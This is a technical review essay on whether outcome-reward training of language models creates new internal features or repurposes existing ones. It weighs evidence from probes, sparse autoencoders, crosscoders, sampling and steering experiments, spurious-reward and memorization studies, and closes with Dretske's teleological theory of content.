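In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model, without using gradients, and checked whether the noisy copy did better on a task. In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, a larger share of the copies improved in larger models. Most of the copies that improved got better at one task and worse at others.

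Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They made up to 5,000 noisy copies, kept the 50 that did best on the training problems, and chose each new answer by a vote among those 50. With the same amount of training compute, the method mostly matched or beat GRPO. This comparison favors their method, because the GRPO models answered only once. On the number puzzle Countdown, a 7-billion-weight OLMo-3 model trained with GRPO reached about 79% when its answer was also chosen by a vote over 50 attempts, while one run of the random method with 2,000 copies reached 70%. A single noisy copy did much worse than the vote.

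Formatting also accounted for much of the gain. When the random method was applied to a 3-billion-weight model, 19.0 points of the gain on GSM8K came from fixing the format of answers that were already right. Another 12.3 points came from problems the model had got wrong, though voting may explain part of that improvement.

Even so, picking the best of 5,000 copies takes only about 12 bits of information, and the noise has nothing to do with the task. Most of the ability must therefore have come from pretraining, and the method scored near zero on networks without it.

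But these copies aren't especially close to the original. The noise typically moved each weight by about 0.005, whereas 400 steps of 0.000003 can move a weight by at most 0.0012, so the random specialists may be quite unlike the models that reward training produces. Choosing among random variants can also yield something new, as it does in evolution. Gan and Isola measured scores, not internal features, and leave open how far the method can go beyond the base model's abilities.

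### What the inference still needs

Concluding from a small weight change that training created no new representation requires assuming that the network responded roughly in proportion to the change. The unit with the threshold shows how that assumption can fail. A large weight change doesn't prove that training created a new representation, either. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves the network's output exactly the same.

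Even a perfect linear fit would not show that training only reweights existing representations. Suppose an early layer computes an error signal, but the weight that would pass it to a later layer is zero. Training raises that weight to 0.1. The output can depend exactly linearly on this weight, yet a probe on the later layer now finds a feature that wasn't there before. Someone who calls this reweighting must also claim that the base model already represented whatever training can assemble from its sensitivities.

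That assumption counts too much as an existing representation. A model with seven billion weights has seven billion sensitivities for every text. With that many, some weighted sum will usually fit almost any labeling of a few thousand examples, even a random one. If all those sums count as existing representations, the claim that rewards create nothing new is nearly as empty as the claim that GPT-2 can already write every proof. The claim is useful only if it is limited to signals that a simple probe can find in the base model or that the base model already uses, and the weights alone don't reveal which signals those are.

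## What changes inside the model during outcome training?

Several studies compare a model's activations at different points in reward training. Most report small changes, largely in features related to a solution's layout. One reports features that seem to be new, but its measure doesn't distinguish new features from existing ones that the model has begun to use differently.

### Following a feature through training

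Researchers can use probes in two ways to compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. They can fit one probe at the start and apply it unchanged to later checkpoints, which tests whether the same direction still carries the information. Or they can fit a new probe at each checkpoint, which tests whether any direction carries it. If training moved an error signal to a different direction, the unchanged probe's AUROC could fall to 0.5, while the refitted probes would score as well as before.

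A probe can only look for a property that someone has thought of and labeled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

z = TopK(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line gives every entry a strength, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line adds up the matching directions (columns of D), weighted by those strengths. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to bring x̂ close to x. Researchers treat each entry as a feature and look at the text where it is strongest to work out what it tracks.

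If we fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, we can't compare their features by number, because the numbering is arbitrary. One dictionary might have plus signs as feature 1 and line breaks as feature 2, and another might have them the other way round. Both rebuild the activations equally well, because a sum doesn't depend on its order. Comparing feature 1 with feature 1 and feature 2 with feature 2 would then show two large changes even if the model hadn't changed at all.

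Pairing the most similar directions helps only partly, because two dictionaries can also divide the same information differently. One might have a single feature for numbers, while the other has separate features for even and odd numbers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* fitted several types of sparse autoencoder to the same activations and compared the directions that reward training had strengthened most. Among the sparser types, the best matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.30. Identical directions would score 1, and random directions scored about 0.05.

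The study's solution, Fixed-SAE Track, pools activations from the untrained model and all the checkpoints, fits one dictionary to the pool, and freezes that dictionary. Feature 4,974 then stands for the same direction at every step.

### An error signal that stays readable

Bangera and Gupta used refitted probes on OLMo-2-1B. They took problems the model had solved and planted one mistake in an early step, by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operation or rescaling a result. The model then wrote the rest of the solution. They decided in advance to report the probe's AUROC at layer 11, on the number in a later step that depended on the mistake. When the mistake was an added 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints. It varied even less for the other two kinds of mistake.

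The probes were strong enough to detect a change. Bangera and Gupta trained a probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones on solutions without mistakes. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but stayed near chance at the reasoning steps, so reward training had clearly changed the activations at the answer but hardly changed them during the reasoning. However, this comparison could not detect a new feature that responds only to mistakes, because the solutions contained none.

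The information about mistakes was there by the first checkpoint, at step 200. In a check of every layer, the probes at layer 6 averaged 0.983, which leaves almost no room for improvement. It is less clear whether the same direction carried the information throughout, since training new probes at each checkpoint would hide a change in direction. Bangera and Gupta suggest that an error detector trained on the base model should keep working during reward training. Applying one unchanged probe to every checkpoint would test that.

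A probe's score also depends on how much data it learns from. When the layer check used about 208 repaired solutions instead of 174, the AUROC rose by about 0.10, more than twice as much as it varied across training. The comparison between checkpoints still holds, but 0.82 doesn't measure how well the model itself recognizes mistakes. The model would also rarely have written the planted mistakes, so the probe may be detecting unlikely text rather than errors.

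The model solved about three more problems at pass@256, and the study has no measurements from before step 200, so there is little new ability to explain.

Bangera and Gupta accept that a probe can read information the model doesn't use. They reply that their method finds a change at the answer token, but this shows only that the probes are sensitive to change. Yuan and colleagues removed a similar signal from a small model and saw little effect on its accuracy. Bangera and Gupta's procedure allows a more direct test, because the model either repairs each planted mistake or carries it through to a wrong answer. If the share of repairs rose while the probe scores stayed flat, the model would probably be relying more on a signal it already had.

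### Operators, line breaks and answer tags

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* applied its shared dictionary to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 points from step 0 to step 600. The dictionary has 12,288 features, of which 32 can be active at once. For each feature f, the study computed the drift

Δ(f) = a(f, 600) − a(f, 0)

where a(f, t) is the feature's average strength at step t. Because the untrained model is in the pool, a new feature should appear as one that is silent at step 0 and active later.

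The change was gradual, and most of it involved about ten features. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of typeset formulas and the start of new steps. Those that weakened respond to connecting phrases and to the objects and units mentioned in the problem. In a model that hadn't gone through instruction tuning, the weakened features also included some that respond to signs of an answer going wrong, such as malformed characters and long runs of line breaks.

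Drift was also greatest near the output. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the next-to-last layer. These sizes are hard to interpret because another table reports drifts of up to 0.81 for single features. The change looks larger by another measure. Among features active before or after training, the share active at both times fell to 0.716.

Worked examples in the prompt shifted the base model's features in a way partly similar to reward training, with a correlation of 0.46. The examples raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the reward-trained model's 76.0%, but on the harder MATH-500 only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model. Examples can therefore produce much of the same shift, but the shift doesn't account for the whole gain on harder problems.

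### What the "around 80%" measures

The paper claims that steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain from reward training. Steering means adding the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's activations while it writes. The study scored the results in three ways. Strict accuracy counts a right answer only if it appears inside the answer tags or box that the reward program checks, while lenient accuracy counts a right answer anywhere in the response. The tag rate is the share of responses that use the required format, whether or not the answer is right.

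| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base model with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After short reward training | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |
| After 2,000 further steps | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.983 |

Steering raised strict accuracy by 0.142 and short reward training raised it by 0.125, so steering recovered about 114% of the gain from short training. It recovered about 40% of the gain from the longer training, so neither comparison gives 80%.

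Steering recovered mostly formatting. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate. The change in tag rate alone would have raised that product from 0.025 to 0.165, and including the change in lenient accuracy brings it to 0.200. In one grade-school problem, the base model and the reward-trained model both worked out the answer, 7, but only the trained model put it in the tags. Steering also works only in a narrow range of strengths, and strict accuracy fell to zero at twice the best strength.

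The scores are multiples of 1/120, which suggests a test set of 120 problems. If so, short reward training raised the number of correct answers on the lenient measure from 33 to 37, and steering raised it to 40. But a second measurement of the base model gave 36, so the short run produced no clear gain in reasoning for steering to recover.

The longer run did better, raising lenient accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408, or from 36 correct answers to 49. The paper describes this run as continuing from the plateau of a shorter one, but the starting scores match the untrained model's, so the gain probably covers all the training. A gain of 13 problems in one run is modest evidence, but better formatting can't explain it, because the lenient measure ignores format. The steering result provides no evidence about this part of the improvement.

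### Old features that stay active longer

The same study also looked for features that matter to the arithmetic, selecting those that met four conditions, including high activity in the base model's rare correct solutions and greater strength after reward training. Removing this set from the reward-trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by no more than 0.008, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly changed. So the model uses these features, at least at this size, but the same tests on models with 3 and 7 billion weights were inconclusive.

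These features can't be new, because they were selected only if they were active in some of the base model's own solutions. Their activity fades as the base model writes a solution but persists in the reward-trained model, which is good evidence that training put existing features to a new use.

Forcing the features to stay active in the base model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reward training. Something else in the trained network must keep them active at the right moments and use them. It could be an old mechanism that training strengthened or a new one, and the dictionary doesn't show which.

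### Do "emerging" features start from nothing?

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the much bolder claim that reward training appears to construct some features "from scratch". The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 58 steps, fitted a dictionary of 24,576 features to layer 16 of the final model, and applied that dictionary to 29 checkpoints. It found 13 of these "emerging" features. One responds to the phrase "The final answer is", another to "we can write" before an equation, and a third to openings such as "Determine the angles".

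A feature counts as emerging if its ReasonScore starts near zero and becomes clearly positive. The score is

(p / P) · Hᵅ − q / Q

where p is the feature's average strength on a chosen list of reasoning words and P is the total for all features on those words. On other words, the corresponding numbers are q and Q. H is 1 if the feature responds evenly to the different groups of reasoning words and lower if it favors a few, and α sets how much this counts.

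A feature with a score of zero can still be active. Suppose H is 1 and a feature supplies 0.1% of all activity on reasoning words and 0.1% of all activity on other words. Its score is zero. If its share on other words later falls to 0.05%, its score becomes positive, and the feature would seem to be emerging even though its share on reasoning words hasn't changed.

"Emerging" therefore means that a feature was not yet tied to reasoning words, and it may have been active from the start. The paper says that none of the 13 is appreciably active early on, but its evidence is the trajectories of their ReasonScores. To show that the features were absent, the researchers would have to measure how strongly each one activates on the same text in the untrained model. The earliest checkpoint is from step 2, though two updates probably changed little.

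Using a dictionary from the final model makes the problem worse. If the base model represented the end of a solution along a slightly different direction, this dictionary would register the signal weakly, and a feature that had only moved would look new. And if each checkpoint is run on its own solutions, the feature for "The final answer is" will become more active simply because the model writes the phrase more often.

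Outcome training probably did not create behaviors such as breaking problems into parts or writing equations. The model already solved 65.0% of MATH-500 before this training, which it could hardly have done without them.

The study also trained separate copies of the model on easy, medium and hard problems. Training on the hard problems, which the base model had failed in all eight attempts, produced 35 features that emerged only in that run, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones. According to the paper, many of the 35 are probably statistical artifacts. The number of emerging features does not measure how much the model has learned to do, since the copy trained on hard problems averaged 31.9% on five mathematics tests, barely above the base model's 30.9%, while the copy trained on medium problems averaged 38.1%.

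### Few new features, but a changing list

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads two models at once. Each feature has a single strength shared by both models, but a separate direction for each model. If a feature's direction has size B for the base model and size T for the trained model, then T / (B + T) measures how specific the feature is to the trained model. A value of 0.5 means both models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means it is almost entirely specific to the trained model.

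Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 math problems, once with GRPO and once by imitating a larger model's solutions. In both cases most features scored near 0.5. Imitation produced many features above 0.8, while GRPO produced few near either extreme. A crosscoder covering the base model and both trained models showed the same pattern, as did a test on a Llama model. They conclude that reward training brings "limited feature innovation" with "sustained feature turnover".

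The first half of that conclusion is well supported, although imitation used a learning rate 50 times as high, so larger weight changes may explain part of the contrast. The evidence for turnover is weaker. At five points in training, Shi and colleagues fitted a new crosscoder and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. The lists overlapped heavily under imitation, but under GRPO adjacent lists shared almost nothing until late in training.

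They warn elsewhere that feature numbers from separately trained crosscoders don't correspond, but they don't explain how they matched features between these five. The numbers must correspond to some extent, because the imitation lists overlapped far more than two random lists of 50 from 10,000 features, which would share 0.25 features on average. But the GRPO result has a simpler explanation. If hardly any features are specific to the reward-trained model, the top 50 are nearly tied, and small differences between crosscoders will reorder them. The list could then change constantly while the model's features stayed much the same.

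Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind the gains on tasks outside mathematics. Using questions that the base model got wrong and the reward-trained model got right, they found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that were stronger on all five tasks after reward training. Switching these features off made the trained models fail between 14% and 46% of those questions. Setting them to a fixed high value made the base models answer between 12.5% and 55.6% correctly. The effects were similar but mostly smaller on two tasks that were not used to choose the features.

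They infer that the base models had the necessary knowledge but didn't activate it. However, they didn't run an important control, setting the same number of random features to the same high value. OpenBookQA, one of the five tasks, has four options per question, so a model that dropped its wrong answer and chose another at random would be right a third of the time. The two base models gained 36.3% and 12.5% on this task. The 55.6% gain on a set of science questions is harder to explain by random switching.

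Some of the original failures may also have come from trouble with the question format rather than a lack of knowledge or reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as guessing among five options, while the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6%. The smaller model may already have encoded many of the correct answers.

*Thinking Sparks!* found a similar contrast between GRPO and distillation in the attention heads. A head that starts to help solve math problems was already in the base network and may have done similar work on other text. Tracing which heads contribute therefore shows that the model uses its heads differently, but not whether it has learned a new feature.

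### What a fixed dictionary can miss

Finding no new features in a dictionary is weak evidence that none formed. The shared dictionary in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* leaves about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a new feature could be in that part.

Rare features are especially easy to miss, because training a dictionary favors entries that help reconstruct many activations. If a new feature is present at only the last three of 13 checkpoints and responds to 1% of the examples, it appears in about 0.2% of the pooled activations, so an entry for it would reduce the reconstruction error only slightly.

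Even a common new feature might not get its own dictionary entry. If its direction lies between two directions already in the dictionary, the autoencoder can approximate it by activating both. The two old features would then appear to grow stronger, as they would under reweighting.

The shared dictionary was also trained only on activations from the last token of the prompt. This makes the comparison fair because every checkpoint processes the same text. However, like *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, the study could miss features that form while the model is writing. Using activations from the solutions would fix this, as long as every checkpoint processed the same solutions rather than its own.

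Researchers could find out how much a dictionary misses by training a model on a task that requires a feature they know the base model lacks, then checking whether the dictionary detects it. The Fixed-SAE Track paper announces a synthetic benchmark for this in its abstract and introduction, with target features known in advance, but reports no results from it. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the method would have detected a new feature if rewards had created one.

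## Can the gains be reproduced from what the base model already has?

Researchers can try to reproduce a trained model's gains using only the base model's representations, instead of searching the trained model for new ones. If they succeed, the gains did not require new representations. Reward training may still have created some, because different processes can produce the same score.

Most of these studies report the share of the gap that a reconstruction closes:

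(reconstruction − base) / (trained − base)

If the base model scores 50%, the trained model 80% and the reconstruction 74%, the reconstruction recovers 80% of the gain. This figure can be misleading for two reasons. Testing the base model under poor conditions lowers its score, which adds points to the gap that are easy to recover. The reconstruction may also use the trained model's output. In the extreme case, the trained model could supply every token, and the base model would close the whole gap by copying.

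### Sampling likelier solutions

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used no help from a trained model and changed only how they sampled from the base model. They aimed to sample each complete solution y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability of y and α = 4. A solution twice as likely as another under the base model then becomes 16 times as likely. This is the earlier formula for ideal reweighting, with log p(y) as the reward and β = 1/3. The base model's probabilities replace the check on the answer, so the method can only help if likely solutions tend to be correct.

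Lowering the sampling temperature also favors likely text, but it works one token at a time. Suppose a model can write only three solutions. One has a probability of 0.4 and starts with A, and the other two have a probability of 0.3 each and start with B. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power makes the model choose A only 16% of the time, because the two solutions that start with B have a combined probability of 0.6. If the probabilities of whole solutions are raised to the fourth power instead, the model chooses A 61% of the time, because the most likely solution starts with A.

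Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, since that would mean adding up p(y)^α over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it, then accepts the new version y′ in place of the old version y with probability

min(1, [p(y′)^α · q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α · q(y′ | y)])

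where q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ when the current text is y. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block.

The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved in one attempt. Karan and Du trained the comparison models with GRPO on other problems from the same collection.

| Starting model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
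| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Power sampling closes about 86% of the gap between the base and reward-trained models for both Qwen models, but low temperature alone closes 67% and 54%. Much of the apparent gain from reward training therefore came from less random sampling. Power sampling closes 61% and 70% of the gap that remains after lowering the temperature.

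Karan and Du also report that power sampling outperforms GRPO by 59.8 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. That result is for Phi, which had already been instruction-tuned. GRPO made this model worse, lowering its score from 21.3% to 13.4%. On the same test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 57.3% with power sampling and 53.7% after GRPO.

Rewriting makes the method generate about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by building samples from the same distribution one token at a time. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) found that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few points where no continuation is clearly the most likely, so rewriting from random positions wastes most of the computation.

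### Where likelihood stops helping

Power sampling did much worse in a later comparison. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without an imitation stage first. Power sampling closed only 18% of the gap between the base and trained models on MATH-500, and 19% and 27% for two other pairs of models. It brought no consistent gain on AIME problems.

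The difference comes partly from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues sampled from the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which already includes much of the benefit of less random sampling. They also made the sampling harder by raising the limit to 8,192 tokens while keeping 16 blocks, so each block could be up to 512 tokens long but still got only ten rewrites. The AIME result may therefore reflect a failure to reach the sharpened distribution rather than a flaw in the distribution.

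Still, some of the trouble probably comes from targeting high-likelihood text. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Once a model has repeated a sentence a few times, another repetition becomes very probable, so the method can favor it. Likelihood is a fair substitute for correctness on easier problems, but on hard ones a common mistake can be more likely than the solution.

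### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues closed much more of the gap by sampling from the base model except where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, given the text so far. In those places, they used the trained model's token. On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% on the first attempt, the trained model 19.3% and this hybrid 18.4%, so it recovered about 90% of the gain.

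The trained model supplied only 4% of the tokens, but that was about 250 per response, because the responses averaged 6,217 tokens. The first of these was always the word "Alright". Making the base model start with "Alright", with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. Also using the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed raised this to about half.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to imitate the later choices with simple rules. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions cut its accuracy to 4.5%, although the trained model writes "Wait" often. In successful hybrid solutions to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and few were visible signs of reflection.

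This shows that most of the gain comes from a small share of the text, but it doesn't reproduce the gain using only what the base model already has. The trained network computed each of those choices from its own activations, which could include new features.

### Borrowing only the timing

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) uses the trained model only to determine when to push the base model toward a reasoning step, and which kind of step. The base model generates every token.

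One hybrid method first averages a trained model's activations over each sentence of its solutions, then fits a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features to those averages. Each feature becomes a category of reasoning step, such as "Applying Known Formulas". For each category, the method trains a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the trained model's next token. During generation, both models process the text. Wherever they disagree on the next token, the trained model's activations select the category and the matching vector steers the base model, with a small network setting the strength.

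Venhoff and colleagues tested this on two sets of competition problems and one set of grade-school problems. For four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained with outcome rewards, the hybrid closed 76% of the gap on average. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they report an average of 11%, although their individual results average 8.5%. For QwQ-32B, which was trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 20%.

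Two of the pairs share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes for a fairer comparison. Guidance from the reward-trained model raised its grade-school score from 69.5% to 95.5%. Guidance from the distilled model raised it from 69.4% to 78.4%, even though steering affected about twice as many tokens. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reward training teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

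On the competition problems, the larger models fell below the 76% average. Steering recovered between 49% and 60% of the gain for the 7- and 32-billion-weight reward-trained pairs, which leaves about half of it unexplained. Even those figures may be too high because of the base scores. Qwen2.5-32B scored lower on grade-school problems than Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that it was losing points for reasons other than arithmetic, such as the prompt format, and steering may have recovered some of those points.

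Venhoff and colleagues argue that such sparse steering can't carry enough information to dictate answers. But choosing among 15 categories at 120 positions in a 1,000-token solution could convey about 470 bits, and an AIME answer needs only ten. The steering probably doesn't encode answers, since nobody trained the categories to do so. A more realistic worry is that the trained model detects mistakes that the base model misses. Choosing to verify a result just after an error requires some signal that something is wrong. If reward training created that signal, the hybrid gets it from the trained model along with the timing.

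Both the timing of the steering and the choice of category mattered in the control experiments. In two of the reward-trained pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the tests. Choosing categories at random cut this to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions recovered only 28% of the gap in the larger model and made the smaller one worse than its base. Timing is therefore a large part of what has to be explained, and it comes from the trained model.

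A stronger reconstruction would use only the base model's activations to choose the moments and categories. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that this could work. They found that the base model's confidence already indicates where reward training changes its predictions most, though choosing the right token at those positions was harder.

### An old direction with a new use

Venhoff and colleagues could not reconstruct one pair, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two models and found a direction in the base model that matters to the distilled model's behavior. Because the second model is distilled, this is evidence about imitation, not outcome-reward training.

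Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They had another language model mark where the distilled model backtracked in 300 of its solutions. They then ran both models over these solutions and recorded the activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each marked place. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average before backtracking to get a single direction.

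Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model greatly increased backtracking, by about as much as adding the distilled model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The base model's direction didn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so later layers of the distilled model must turn it into backtracking.

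This closely matches the invented case of an old error signal put to a new use. But something in the later layers must have changed too, and the experiment doesn't identify it. Such a change would fit with Venhoff and colleagues being unable to reproduce this model's gains by steering its base model, because the base model may lack whatever responds to the signal.

Ward and colleagues needed the distilled model to find the direction, because it wrote the solutions and its behavior determined which passages to compare. The base model's activations distinguish those passages when it reads them, but it might rarely enter the same state when writing its own text. The direction is also active across much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Random noise also increased the use of "Wait", though by less. The direction therefore helps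 trigger backtracking, but nobody has shown what it represents, so it is hard to say whether that changed with its new use.

The closest counterpart for reward training is in Fixed-SAE Track, which found that old arithmetic features stay active longer. However, steering in that study mostly restored the answer format.

### Vectors trained by rewards

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a single steering vector with outcome rewards on math problems, without guidance from a trained model. They kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It, an instruction-tuned model, frozen. They added the same vector at every token, so it couldn't be applied selectively.

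A vector at the last layer doesn't pass through any later layers, so for any given text, every layer computes what it did before. The vector only makes certain tokens more probable. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full reward training, averaged over six mathematics tests, so that part of the gain needs no new feature.

Most of the vector's effect was on the first word of the solution, where it made "To" more likely. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the best word was "Step", and the vector closed only a modest part of the gap. As with "Alright", the opening word seems to steer the model into a style of solution that it already handles well.

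Sinii and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which again lowers the base model's score and makes the gap look larger. When they always took the most probable token instead, a single vector at any one of several layers matched a set of vectors trained at every layer. Their explanation is that a single vector can't reduce the randomness of the model's choices enough.

Vectors in earlier layers support a weaker conclusion. Adding a constant to a unit's input is equivalent to changing its threshold, which was enough to create an error feature in the earlier example. An early vector could create a feature the same way, even with every original weight frozen, but only one that the frozen weights can compute once the vector shifts their inputs.

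### Rewards that know nothing about the answer

If the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, the model can't learn correctness from them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards, without help from any other model. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, nearly three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

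"Spurious Rewards" attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, which stops GRPO from rewarding changes in a token's probability beyond a set range. Suppose the range is 20% either way and a token starts with a probability of 0.85. The limits are then 0.68 and 1.02, and no probability can reach the upper one. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally on average, so the pushes cancel out within the range. If the probability falls below 0.68, clipping removes the downward pushes and leaves the upward ones. The upper limit never removes upward pushes for this token, so tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely.

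Whether spurious rewards help depends on what the model was already likely to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it never runs, and Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that even a small difference in earlier training can change the outcome. It trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B, separated by only 5 billion tokens of training, on exactly the same stored solutions with the same random rewards, and got different results.

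### Reasoning or recall?

A later explanation is that Qwen had memorized the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. On problems published after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced the missing text exactly for any problem. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the gains from random rewards also largely vanish on AIME 2025.

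*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds that layers 18 to 20 of Qwen2.5 trigger this recall of memorized answers and that later layers adapt to it. Scaling the inputs to certain neurons strengthened or suppressed the effect.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the memorization account, arguing that its training problems did not overlap with Qwen's training data, though Qwen could still have memorized the test problems. The paper attributes the effect of clipping to changes in how random the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* reports a third explanation, that stronger models benefit from random rewards whatever their family, and considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

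Much of the gain may not have needed training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template. Without the template, and always taking the most probable token, the untrained model scored about as well as the trained versions. Reward training therefore worked in part by helping the model handle an unfamiliar prompt.

If memorization explains the gains from random rewards, those gains show only that the model could already recall answers, not that it could already do the reasoning. Karan and Du's results with Qwen on MATH500 have the same weakness, because power sampling favors highly probable text, and a memorized solution is highly probable. Memorization may not explain all of the gains, though. Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling also raised Llama-3.2-3B's MATH500 score from 46.2% to 49.7%.

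Wu and colleagues also generated random arithmetic problems, with 5 or 10 operations, that no model could have memorized. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. After training with correct rewards, the model's average score exceeded the base model's best of 16 attempts.

So rewards that track correctness matter when recall can't help. This doesn't show that these rewards created a new skill, since 16 attempts are few and the correct rewards gave partial credit for close answers. Partial credit lets a model learn even when every attempt in a group is wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model applying single-step arithmetic, which it already did well, to longer calculations.

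## Could a reward give an existing representation new content?

If reward training gives an existing feature a new use, what the feature represents may also change. Suppose a signal is high after a wrong line. Its content may change from "a correction usually follows here" to "this step is wrong", even though its values stay the same.

The argument that this can happen has three premises.

1. What a state represents depends partly on which information led a selection process to keep or strengthen it.
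2. Outcome rewards strengthen a state when the information it carries leads to correct results.
3. Producing correct results is a different standard from predicting text.

If all three premises are true, a feature can gain content during reward training without changing. The first premise is a theory of representation, and many philosophers reject it. The second depends on how the training algorithm works.

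### Content from selection

As Fodor's example of the horse in bad light showed, a theory of content needs a standard that a state can fail to meet. Teleological theories take that standard from biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because natural selection favored hearts for pumping it. Hearts also thump, but that is a side effect. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function but fails to perform it. In the same way, a state could have the function of carrying information about dogs and fail to perform it when only a horse is there.

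The philosopher Fred Dretske applied this idea to learning in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) illustrates the theory with a rat in a box. When a light is on, pressing a bar releases food. Before training, the rat already has a perceptual state that occurs when the light is on, but this state doesn't affect whether the rat presses the bar. After training, the state makes the rat press it. In Dretske's account, conditioning built this link because the state indicated that the light was on, a process he calls recruitment. The state thereby acquired the function of indicating the light, and so came to represent it.

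Recruitment only requires a change in what the perceptual state causes; the state itself can stay the same. The invented error signal fits this pattern, except that text prediction may already have given it content.

*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) explains the role Dretske gives to the past. A drop in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heater. The thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine because of how someone wired it, which Dretske calls the structuring cause. In the language model, the wrong line triggers the correction, and the history of rewards would explain why a wrong line has that effect.

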